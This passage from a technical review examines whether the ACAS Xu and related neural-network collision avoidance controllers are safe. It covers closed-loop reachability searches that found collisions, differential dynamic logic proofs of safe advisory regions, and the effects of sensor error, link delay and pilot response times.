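They prove that this process eventually either shows a rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original one. Suppose a small ball of initial states all receive the same advisories and all end in an NMAC. Each second of flight is reversible, so the ball's end states fill a region of nonzero size within the unsafe set. Once the partitions are small enough, one of them fits inside that region, and every path traced back from it gives a real collision in the original system.

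### The collisions

The very first grid was fine enough. The search found routes to a collision in the rounded system, and when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, those collided too. The order in which they searched the partitions changed which collision came up first, but one usually appeared in less than a minute. They describe four cases in detail:

| Case | Ownship's speed | Intruder's speed | Altitude | Final distance |
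|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder from the side | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | Same | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | Same | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | Converging, τ starts at 75 s | 498.5 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | Same | 471 ft |

In the first case, the network orders a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft collide 56 seconds later. Under the same plant model, 18 seconds of that turn followed by COC would have kept the aircraft about 1,200 feet apart, so the first order was sound and the existing range was sufficient. The NMAC happened because the network kept ordering right turns until the ownship had turned 102 degrees and met the intruder. Bak and Tran suggest retraining the networks for a longer range, which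 this case did not require, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since COC leaves the pilot free to turn.

In the tail chase, the intruder comes from behind and to the left, almost ten times as fast as the ownship. The ownship is moving away from the intruder's path, which runs to its right, and if it had flown straight on, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. But with the intruder still nine nautical miles away, the network commands a weak right turn. It commands only right turns for the next 54 seconds, which brings the ownship back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran call this case particularly concerning because the system caused the collision. A low risk ratio does not rule out such collisions.

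The case with the slow intruder lasts more than two and a half minutes. The network first advises COC, then a weak left turn for 86 seconds. By then the intruder is almost directly behind, 4,852 feet away. The intruder's direction θ is given to the networks as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends of this range mean "directly behind". As the intruder passes directly behind, its direction changes by only about 1.3 degrees, but θ jumps from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees. In that second the network switches from weak left to strong right, which it advises until the NMAC.

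Bak and Tran call the jump a likely cause. The switch mattered, because under the plant model an ownship that had kept its weak left turn would have passed about 700 feet from the intruder. It is less certain that the jump caused the switch, since they report no test that separates the two. A correctly solved table should give the same scores at both ends of the range, but a network might not, as with the relative heading ψ in property 3. If the jump is the cause, this is a compression error, and a network that takes the intruder's position as x and y coordinates would not have this jump in its inputs.

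The case with the fast ownship is the least conclusive. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart at the decisive moment, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. The result also depends on how the software chooses between networks as τ counts down. Bak and Tran list a network for a τ of 50 seconds where Julian and colleagues have one for 40. In the published trace, the software changes networks at 55 and 35 seconds, which fits a value of 50. With 40, it would change at 50 and 30 seconds. The advisory is weak right before and after each change, so the difference may not matter, but only a new run could show that. The other three cases use only the networks for a τ of zero, so they are unaffected.

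Three of the four intruders fly close to or above the speed of sound, and in two of those cases the ownship is slower than many light aircraft. An encounter model would rarely produce such pairs, and the search does not measure how often they occur. In the case with the slow intruder, both aircraft fly at ordinary speeds. Random simulation, which a later section compares with this search, seldom finds such collisions.

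### What Bak and Tran proved

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast ownship. They restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, let the intruder fly at any speed up to 1,200, and halved the grid steps for position and speed. The program checked 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, and found no route from a collision back to an initial state. When they lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000, the proof failed, and refining the grid further led them to the fast-ownship collision.

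The proof applies to the rounded system. Bak and Tran state that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way for the proof to cover it. That may be acceptable, since the networks would still replace the large table and rounding would move each position by at most 125 feet along each axis. Rounding would also help with the floating-point problem, because an engineer could run the actual onboard code on every grid cell instead of reasoning about it in exact arithmetic. The backward steps would still rely on numerical calculations.

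Checking only once a second is a more serious limit. At the speeds in this proof, two aircraft can pass through each other's unsafe circle between checks. Bak and Tran explain that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the initial set, but they did not do this. The half of the proof in which τ counts down also presumably uses the list with 50 seconds instead of 40.

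The proof covers ownships that fly at 592 to 711 knots, faster than airliners cruise. Few unmanned aircraft reach such speeds, so these are the speeds at which ACAS Xu is least likely to operate.

### Other closed-loop studies

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied forward reachability to their own system, HorizontalCAS, because some of the ACAS X systems were not public. HorizontalCAS is a notional copy of an early ACAS Xu, with 40 smaller networks. It fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. They divided the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells and used 227 processor-hours to find the advisories the networks can give in each. With exact turn rates, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The set of reachable states stops changing 115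 seconds after τ reaches zero, so this minimum separation holds at all later times.

The proof failed when turn rates were allowed to vary slightly more, because an NMAC became reachable in the analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerting and trained new networks, which alerted more often and stayed safe when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be off by 5% of the distance.

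A proof has to assume gentler manoeuvres by the intruder than the decision problem does. In the HorizontalCAS decision problem, the intruder may turn by up to 1 degree per second, but a proof has to rule out even the unlikely NMACs that the computed advisories allow. If the intruder can manoeuvre as well as the ownship, it can always chase the ownship down, and no proof will succeed for any controller. Every closed-loop guarantee therefore includes an assumption about the intruder, including the proofs in differential dynamic logic discussed in the next section.

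Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, examined the five ACAS Xu networks for a τ of zero. They tracked the aircraft continuously instead of checking once a second, and each advisory took effect one second after the measurement it was based on. The ownship flew at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and the ownship first detected the intruder from 8,000 feet away. They split the starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. In about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states.

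The other 9.7% are undecided, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. At least a few are unsafe. If the intruder appears exactly head-on at 8,000 feet, even a strong turn that begins one second later leaves only about 485 feet between the aircraft as they pass, so no advisory could prevent the NMAC. The method was least successful for intruders that approached from the front left or front right, where it proved only about 75% of the starting states safe. Clavière and colleagues suggest that onboard software could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

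In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson, Bak, Tran and colleagues tested the same five networks in ten scenarios on a collision course. Each scenario fixes both aircraft's speeds and lets the ownship start anywhere in a box 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet deep. In nine of them the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because flight rules normally keep opposing traffic at different altitudes. Two verification tools proved all ten scenarios safe, one in about three minutes per scenario and the other in about 39 hours.

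One of the ten proved scenarios is a tail chase in which the intruder comes from directly behind at 900 feet per second, the ownship flies at 463, and the networks turn the ownship out of the way. In the tail chase that ended in a collision, the ownship flew at 114 feet per second and the headings differed by 17 degrees, so the two results are consistent. They show that a proof for one scenario implies little about similar ones. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that their scenarios do not cover the whole range of encounters.

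In simulations of the tail chase that was proved safe, the ownship's sideways positions in the two tools also differed, by 243 feet on average. The differences were under a foot in eight of the ten scenarios, and the other exception was the head-on scenario. In both exceptions, the intruder starts exactly in line with the ownship, so the best left turn and the best right turn are probably almost equally good, and a tiny difference in the calculation may change the advisory. The proofs succeeded anyway because both resulting paths were safe.

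Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, add random error to the intruder's measured position. They use one program to find the advisories a network can give and another to follow the aircraft's paths. Because the second program learns from simulated flights how much a small change at the start alters the path, its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

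In all these studies there is a single intruder, which flies straight and at constant speed apart from the 0.2-degree variation in the retrained HorizontalCAS. They differ mainly in the following respects:

| Study | Controller | Encounters | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | 40 HorizontalCAS networks | Speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, any direction | Checked once a second | Safe with exact turn rates; no proof with equal speeds or 5% position error |
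| Clavière and colleagues | 5 ACAS Xu networks | Speeds of 700 and 600 ft/s, same altitude, detection at 8,000 ft | Every instant, advisory delayed by 1 second | 90.3% of starting states safe, the rest undecided |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 5 ACAS Xu networks | Ten scenarios with fixed speeds, same altitude | One decision every 2 seconds | All ten safe |
| Bak and Tran | 45 ACAS Xu networks, rounded inputs for the proof | Whole speed range, any direction, same or converging altitude | Checked once a second | Safe for ownships at 1,000–1,200 ft/s; collisions in the original networks at lower speeds |
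| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | ACAS Xu networks | Chosen scenarios with a noisy intruder position | Step by step | Statistical guarantee |

Fixed speeds are the most restrictive assumption in the table. A proof for speeds of exactly 700 and 600 feet per second does not cover 701 and 600, and real aircraft never hold a speed exactly. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute to prove the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, but aircraft using the same networks can collide at other speeds.

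### Prototype networks and the standard's logic

The collisions and the proofs both concern prototype networks, and Bak and Tran put "Early Prototype" in their title. The 2020 standard uses tables instead, and it can also order a climb or descent. At the required 1,000 feet per minute, an aircraft gains 100 feet of altitude in about six seconds, and the tail chase allowed almost a minute for this. So neither the collisions nor the proofs are evidence of how equipment built to the standard would perform in the same encounters.

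Even for the prototype, Bak and Tran tested only part of the system. They gave one exact state to one network and followed the best score, without averaging over the tracker's samples or adding online costs. Either step might have prevented some collisions or caused others. They also did not compare the networks with the table that the networks imitate. In the first two cases, the table may contain the same error. Someone with access to the table could check this by looking up the states along each trace.

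The reply does not justify the step from single decisions to safe flight. Katz and colleagues proved properties 3 and 4 for all five networks with a τ of zero, and three of the four collisions involve only those five. In the tail chase, these networks steer an aircraft into a collision when it would otherwise have missed the other aircraft by most of a mile. Premise 5 is false for the networks about which researchers have proved the most, so nobody can assume it for another network without a closed-loop analysis.

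Such an analysis looks feasible for the standard's own logic. The backward search only has to run the controller on each grid cell, so it would work for a table as well as for a network. The state would have to include altitude, climb rate and whatever the surrounding code stores between decisions, so the search would be much larger. The result would still depend on the assumption about how the intruder flies.

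## Deriving the network's specification from a proof about aircraft motion

Katz and colleagues wrote properties that describe how the ACAS Xu networks ought to behave, and Bak and Tran searched for collisions that finished networks would allow. An engineer can also start from the motion of the aircraft, prove which advisories keep them apart in each state, and require the controller to choose only those. This requirement doesn't depend on someone's judgment of what good advice is (premise 4). If the proof covers a whole flight, a controller that meets the requirement at every decision is safe for the whole flight (premise 5), as long as the aircraft move as the model assumes.

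The main results of this kind concern the ACAS X logic for airliners, which orders climbs and descents, so they do not apply directly to the ACAS Xu networks, which order turns.

### A safe region for one climb order

One ACAS X advisory tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The design assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity or harder, about 8 feet per second every second, until the aircraft reaches that rate. Suppose that the aircraft are level and head-on, and that the pilot responds at once. The ownship reaches 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. From then on, t seconds after the order, it has gained at least

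25t − 39 feet

The aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally after

t = (r − 500) / c

seconds, where r is their horizontal distance and c is their closing speed. If the intruder is h feet above the ownship, the climb prevents an NMAC when the height gained by that moment exceeds h by more than the NMAC limit of 100 feet:

25t − 39 > h + 100

For an intruder at the same altitude, t must be more than 5.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the order therefore works if the intruder is at least 4,950 feet away.

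The ownship keeps climbing, so the vertical gap only grows after that moment. A pilot who climbs faster than ordered is higher at every moment, so checking the lowest path that complies with the order is enough. The intruder positions that pass this check form the order's safe region.

The safe region is smaller when the pilot responds slowly. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding, the order takes 10.6 seconds to work instead of 5.6. Jeannin and colleagues also let the ownship manoeuvre freely during the delay, within a limit on its vertical acceleration. If that limit is half the force of gravity, the worst case is a pilot who accelerates downwards for the full 5 seconds. By the end of the delay the aircraft is descending at 80 feet per second, and the order takes about 45 seconds to work. They concede that such behaviour may be unrealistic.

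The head-on analysis needs only a small change to cover aircraft that are not head-on. If the aircraft fly straight and would pass n feet apart sideways, the 500-foot limit shrinks to √(500² − n²), which is 400 feet for n = 300. If n is more than 500, they cannot have an NMAC.

### A proof without a time limit

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Its programs contain choices, tests and differential equations, and they can repeat any number of times. A simplified version of the theorem in Jeannin and colleagues reads

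safe region → [(advise; fly)*] no NMAC

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means "any number of repetitions". In the "advise" step, the system either keeps the current order or switches to another whose safe region contains the intruder. In the "fly" step, the pilot picks any acceleration that complies with the order, and the aircraft move for any length of time. The theorem therefore covers a set of controllers, known as a control envelope.

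There are infinitely many runs, so the proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out an NMAC. The invariant is that the intruder lies in the safe region of the current order. It survives flying under that order because the rest of the lowest complying path is part of the path already checked, and it survives a switch because a new order is allowed only if the intruder lies in its safe region. The proof therefore holds for unlimited time and for every moment between decisions, whereas Bak and Tran checked for an NMAC only once a second.

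KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks each step. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that it has also been instrumental in verifying ground robots and railway systems.

The safe region has two formulations. The implicit one requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future time, which is convenient for proofs. The explicit one is a list of inequalities like the one above, which a computer can evaluate quickly. Jeannin and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which studies how to change a verified model without proving everything again, uses this pair as a test case. Once the theorem is proved for the implicit form, the paper's method extends it to the explicit form with little extra work. This makes the proofs easier to maintain but adds no new guarantee about aircraft.

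### 648 billion table entries

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) presented the first version of this analysis, which required each order to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. The ACAS X developers found this too restrictive. Early in an encounter, their system deliberately gives a mild order such as "do not climb" and strengthens it later if necessary.

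Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a weaker condition. An order is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later order can still make it safe. To test this, they compute the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach before the next order takes effect. A climb order passes if the strongest climb would be safe from the lowest position, or if the strongest reversal would be safe from the highest. For a descent order, the two positions are swapped.

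They then compared both conditions with the tables of "run 13", a development version of ACAS X. A cluster of 480 processor cores took about eight days to go through 648 billion states. A state counted as a disagreement if the table's advisory failed the condition and another advisory would have passed. They repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration limits, which gave these ranges:

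| | Order must be safe on its own | Order must be safeable |
|---|---|---|
| States checked | About 196 billion, with COC as the previous advisory | 648 billion |
| Disagreements | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
| States where no advisory passes | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The developers regarded many of the disagreements in the first column as false alarms. When the researchers turned them into test encounters for the full system, the system resolved many with later orders. Others reflect the designers' trade-off between risk and alerts. Aircraft that climb or descend fast also often level off by themselves.

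Some disagreements were real faults. In one, the ownship climbs at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. If both keep their velocities, they reach the same altitude while still about 1,900 feet apart, and there is no NMAC. But the table's order is not to climb. If the pilot obeys at once, the ownship levels off about 70 feet higher and the intruder descends onto it, unless a later order intervenes. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it.

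The safeable disagreements are fewer but more serious, because there may be no later order that can help. In one example, both aircraft are descending, the intruder is 300 feet higher, and the horizontal gap of 1,500 feet closes at only 90 feet per second. The table orders the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. Even the strongest descent order, 2,500 feet per minute, would not be enough to escape, but a climb would have worked. The researchers passed such cases to the developers as stress tests.

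Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. It covers the grid points but not the interpolated scores between them, and it assumes the system has exact state information. Their conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so some disagreements may be harmless.

### Linear conditions for VerticalCAS

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, applied the safeable condition to neural networks. They built VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The inputs are the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds and τ, which here means the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.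 (In the ACAS Xu networks, τ refers to vertical separation.)

Reluplex accepts only linear conditions on a network's own inputs, so the researchers had to adapt the safeable regions in three ways.

- The networks receive τ but not the closing speed, which determines how long the aircraft stay within 500 feet horizontally. In a head-on encounter this takes 1.25 seconds at 800 feet per second and 20 seconds at 50. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate again.
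- The boundaries change with the ownship's vertical speed. They divided the speeds into 100 ranges and used the worst speed in each.
- The boundaries are curved. They replaced the curves with line segments, placed so that the region to be searched could only grow, and cut that region into thin slices.

For each slice, Reluplex searched for an input where the network's best advisory is not safeable but another advisory is safeable. The 42,032 searches took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples. Reluplex therefore found a counterexample in 9.4% of the slices (the paper prints 9.14%), but the percentage of states or flights affected may be different.

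About two thirds of the counterexamples are COC advisories, some of them in states where a collision is imminent. This may be partly because the underlying decision problem tends to produce COC advisories when an NMAC is unavoidable. The researchers had already worked around this by using the advisory for τ = 6 whenever less than 6 seconds remain. They do not report what the table advises at the counterexamples, so it is unclear how many result from compression errors and how many from flaws in the table.

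Other counterexamples come from the requirement itself. In some encounters, the region where only a climb works and the region where only a descent works meet at a single point. A network would have to switch from one to the other exactly there, and an approximation will always miss slightly. Julian and colleagues suggest checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable. This would remove the impossible requirement but also leave out the states where only one advisory can prevent an NMAC. A guarantee would then need another argument that aircraft stay out of those states.

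### Transferring the proof to a network

The 2019 study derived its linear conditions by hand, and no formal proof connected the results of the searches to the theorem about flight. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, supply that connection. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a control envelope with a proof in differential dynamic logic, together with its invariant.
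2. Use ModelPlex, an existing tool, to turn the envelope into a formula that states which advisories it permits in each state.
3. Search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's advisory violates the formula.
4. If no such state exists, conclude that the network is one of the controllers the theorem covers.

The last step works by induction. The invariant holds at the start, so the network's first advisory is permitted. The theorem guarantees that the invariant still holds after the following stretch of flight, so the next advisory is permitted too, and so on without limit. A search over single runs of the network is therefore enough to support a conclusion about whole flights. Unlike the reachability studies of the horizontal networks, this method doesn't require computing where the aircraft could be after each decision.

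The formulas contain products of variables, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program, N3V, that approximates the formulas with linear ones and passes the resulting problems to an ordinary verifier. The verifier may report a counterexample that exists only because of the approximation. Around any reported counterexample, each ReLU stays in one state, so the network is linear there. N3V can therefore check the original formulas exactly in that region, using only the few input variables. Teuber and colleagues prove that N3V reports a violation if and only if there is one within the stated input ranges.

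The formulas also combine many conditions with "and" and "or". For one network, splitting them in the obvious way could produce 39 trillion cases, whereas N3V needed about 19,000 searches.

Teuber and colleagues tested eight of the VerticalCAS networks, all except the one for a previous advisory of COC. They used the first theorem of Jeannin and colleagues, which assumes that the pilot responds at once and requires every advisory to be safe on its own. The intruder flew level, τ ranged from 6 to 40 seconds, and altitude differences went up to 8,000 feet.

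| Previous advisory | Result | Run time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Hours to the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
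| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the previous order is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The network then orders a descent at the same rate, and an NMAC follows 6 seconds later. For the six unsafe networks, N3V lists every region that contains a violation, so an engineer knows where to retrain the network or switch to a backup controller. Some of these violations may be ones that a later order could have corrected, like those the ACAS X developers had dismissed as false alarms.

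The two positive results are narrow. When intruders could climb or descend, an incomplete search found counterexamples for both of these networks too. The analysis also ignores COC advisories, so a network that always advised COC would count as safe. After a COC, the pilot may fly in a way that breaks the invariant, so the guarantee without a time limit applies only until the network first advises COC. Jeannin and colleagues' model with pilot delay permits COC only if some order would still work after a further wait, but Teuber and colleagues did not use this condition.

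### The assumptions behind the derived requirement

Premise 4 is much stronger for a requirement derived this way. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks requires a turn when less than a second remains, whereas a safe region gives the latest moment at which an order still works, for any speed. People still have to choose what counts as acceptable. The number of disagreements with the ACAS X tables fell from about 15 billion to under 1 billion because the researchers changed the requirement while keeping the table the same.

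Premise 5 becomes a theorem if the encounter starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and a permitted advisory is always available. The theorem does not apply to the more than 10 billion states in the table where no advisory passed the test. Jeannin and colleagues did not formally prove that a system that has given only safeable advisories can always find another one.

The theorem also requires both aircraft to keep a constant horizontal velocity, the intruder to keep a constant vertical speed, and the pilot to accelerate as ordered within the assumed delay. An intruder with its own collision avoidance equipment is unlikely to keep a constant vertical speed, because it will also receive orders to climb or descend. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, use hybrid games, which can represent an intruder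 that chooses its own manoeuvres. A proof about such a game has to show that one player can succeed whatever the other does.

The assumption of an exact state can be partly relaxed. The theorem holds for any NMAC limits, so an engineer who expects altitude errors of up to 50 feet can use a vertical limit of 150 feet instead of 100. In the first example, the climb order would then need 7.6 seconds instead of 5.6. Averaging over the tracker's samples is harder to handle, because a rule that holds for every sample can fail for the average, as with "COC is never best".

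VerticalCAS also differs from ACAS Xa, the airliner system, which has more advisories, reads its scores from tables and uses further rules to pick an advisory. The check of ACAS Xa's tables covered a development version.

Before the method could be applied to the ACAS Xu networks, someone would have to derive safe regions for turns, which Jeannin and colleagues left to future work. A turning aircraft's position involves sines and cosines, while N3V handles only polynomials, so the regions would need polynomial bounds. Size would be a lesser obstacle, since the ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs against 270 in VerticalCAS.

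Even with such regions, the original networks would fail the test over their full range of speeds, because Bak and Tran found collisions that begin 10 nautical miles apart. The aircraft's software could instead evaluate the formula from ModelPlex during flight and replace any advisory that violates it. This would not require a proof about the network, but a permitted advisory would have to be available whenever the network's choice fails.

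## Sensors, surrounding software and pilots

A formula that checks advisories in flight can use only the positions that the sensors report, and it checks nothing after the software issues an order. A proof about a network has the same two limits. Safety in the air therefore also depends on premise 6, that the reported positions are close to the true ones and that the aircraft carries out the order in time.

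*Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, by Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, describes the whole chain for equipment built to the standard. Sensors measure where the intruder is, a tracking program turns the measurements into an estimated state, and the logic selects an advisory. A radio link carries the advisory to a ground control station, which displays it to the remote pilot. The pilot's command goes back over the link to the autopilot, which turns the aircraft. The autopilot may also respond to the advisory on its own, and the pilot can then override it.

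### The same order with and without a delay

Two aircraft at the same height fly head-on at 600 feet per second each. When they are 12,000 feet apart, 10 seconds before they would meet, the network orders a strong turn. After t seconds of turning, the ownship has moved sideways by

(v / ω) × (1 − cos ωt)

where v is its speed and ω its turn rate. At 3 degrees per second, v / ω is about 11,460 feet.

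If the ownship turns at once, it has 10 seconds, and the aircraft pass about 1,550 feet apart. If it starts five seconds late, they pass about 390 feet apart, which is an NMAC. Halving the time cuts the distance to about a quarter because the aircraft has to change its heading before it moves far sideways.

The network received the same input and gave the same order in both flights, so a proof about that order holds for both. The turn has to begin within about 4.3 seconds to prevent the NMAC. With a delay of 5 seconds, the network would have to give the order at a distance of at least 12,800 feet.

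### From the sensors to the reported state

ACAS Xu can interrogate an intruder's transponder and use the reply to work out the intruder's distance and direction. It also uses its own radar and ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast), the position reports that many aircraft broadcast.

The radar covers much less airspace than ADS-B. For a NASA trial, Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020), in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)*, assumed that ADS-B reaches 20 nautical miles in every direction. Their simulated radar reached 6.7 nautical miles and covered 110 degrees horizontally and 15 degrees vertically. Such a radar would have missed the intruder in Bak and Tran's tail chase, because the intruder came from behind. At 6.7 nautical miles, a one-degree error in direction also shifts an intruder's measured position about 710 feet sideways.

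The tracking program smooths out random errors, but this makes it slow to detect a turn. If an intruder flying at 600 feet per second starts turning at 3 degrees per second and the tracker lags two seconds behind, the reported heading is 6 degrees off, which shifts the intruder's expected position 10 seconds later by about 630 feet. The program also has to determine whether a radar echo and a transponder reply come from the same aircraft. If it gets this wrong, it may report two intruders to the logic where there is one, or one where there are two.

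Errors in vertical speed affect which network the system uses. If an intruder is 500 feet above the ownship and the gap closes at 1,000 feet per minute, it will be within 100 feet vertically after 24 seconds. If the tracker reports 750 feet per minute instead, the calculated time is 32 seconds. A system that picks the nearest value of τ would then use the network for τ = 40 seconds instead of the one for τ = 20 seconds.

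A proof about a network covers reported states, so to cover true states, a verifier has to enlarge the input ranges by the largest possible error. If the distance may be wrong by 100 feet, a proof guarantees property 3 for true distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet only if it covers reported distances of 1,400 to 1,900 feet. The verifier has to enlarge the ranges of the other inputs too, and choosing the advisory from several weighted samples adds the complications described earlier. Larger ranges make a proof more likely to fail, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they let the position be off by 5%.

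### From the advisory to the turn

American standards for detect-and-avoid systems allow up to 1 second for the link down to the control station, 0.5 seconds for the traffic display and 1 second for the link back up. The remote pilot should respond to a first order within 5 seconds, and to a later order in the same dimension within 2.5 seconds. In their simulations, Stroeve and colleagues add the link and display delays to the pilot's delay.

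*ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results* (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019) describes NASA's first test with pilots, who were slow to respond to advisories. They took an average of 4.5 seconds to respond to an advisory to climb or descend, 7.4 seconds for a turn, and 9.1 seconds when both came at once. In the head-on example, a turn that starts 7.4 seconds late leaves about 100 feet between the aircraft. Each part of the test involved only five pilots, who responded to prepared advisories with no other traffic or tasks.

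The researchers then changed the control station so that it filled in the ordered heading or altitude and the pilot only had to click "Send". Sixteen active-duty pilots of unmanned aircraft tested this version. Each flew a simulated MQ-9, a large military unmanned aircraft, on four missions of about 45 minutes, while retired controllers and other pilots supplied radio traffic. The simulation included sensor noise. The system issued collision avoidance advisories in 207 encounters, and in two thirds of these it ordered only turns.

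The pilots responded to first orders in 2.9 seconds on average, and within 5 seconds in 97% of cases. For later orders the average was 2.7 seconds, and 70% of responses met the 2.5-second limit. In the head-on example, a pilot who responded to the first order in the average 2.9 seconds would avoid the NMAC, missing the other aircraft by about 790 feet. If the link and display add their full 2.5 seconds, the miss distance shrinks to about 330 feet, so a typical pilot with equipment that meets the standard could still act too late to avoid the NMAC.

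### Orders that keep changing

In early tests, the target heading in a horizontal advisory changed as often as once a second, so the researchers limited the display to one change every five seconds. The pilots still received four or five target headings per horizontal advisory. They complied with 94% of vertical orders. Compliance with horizontal orders in the same trial fell from 94% at first to under 50% from the fourth update onwards, according to Stroeve and colleagues.

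The fall is less alarming than it looks because the pilots were usually still turning in the ordered direction when the next heading arrived. They told the researchers that they were "already headed that direction", and Smith, Rorie and colleagues report in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* that pilots regarded the updates as redundant. But ignoring an update can matter. When Monk and colleagues tried a newer version of the logic in a dozen encounters, the first update came after about 11 seconds and tended to enlarge the turn, and the second tended to reduce it. A pilot who ignored the first would stop turning too early.

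None of the closed-loop proofs of the horizontal networks covers a pilot who keeps flying to an old heading while the network issues new ones.

The trial also gives a rather favourable picture of pilots, because each mission contained six scripted conflicts and the pilots expected them. An airline crew may fly thousands of hours between advisories. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) cites a response probability of 56% for pilots of manned aircraft, estimated from advisories that aircraft sent to the ground. The two factors that mattered most were whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent and whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach. The figure covers vertical advisories to pilots in a cockpit, who can look out of the window and decide that an advisory is unnecessary.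 Remote pilots cannot do that, so the rate may not apply to them.

### Errors outside the decision logic

The most instructive fault in the trial was in the display software. The control station could send the aircraft only an altitude, not a climb rate, so the researchers converted ACAS Xu's "remain well clear" guidance from climb rates to avoid into altitudes to avoid. Their formula ignored the simulated aircraft's maximum climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute. If only a faster climb was safe under the guidance, the display could still show a higher altitude as safe, and the aircraft would climb towards it too slowly.

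Nine times, pilots lost the required distance from an intruder that broadcast its position and first triggered a "remain well clear" alert. Six of these losses came from this conversion. In the other three, a pilot returned to course too soon, chose a poor manoeuvre, or waited too long for a controller on a busy frequency. A proof about the decision logic would not have covered any of these losses.

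Limited radar range caused more trouble than any of these. In 37 of 65 encounters with intruders that only the radar could detect, the collision avoidance function issued an order before the pilot had manoeuvred. The system lost the required distance in about 35% of these encounters, compared with 5% for intruders with ADS-B, though the orders kept the losses small.

### Other equipment and other intruders

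When two aircraft both carry TCAS II or ACAS Xa, they use active coordination, in which their equipment exchanges messages so that one climbs while the other descends. In responsive coordination, only one aircraft has to adapt to the other.

An aircraft that follows only turning advisories, like those of the prototype networks, remains free to climb or descend. To test what happens if it climbs or descends at the worst moment, Londner (2015), in *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories*, simulated several million encounters between an unmanned aircraft with ACAS Xu and a manned one with TCAS II or ACAS Xa. When first told to turn, the unmanned aircraft instead changed its climb rate to move towards the manned aircraft's intended path.

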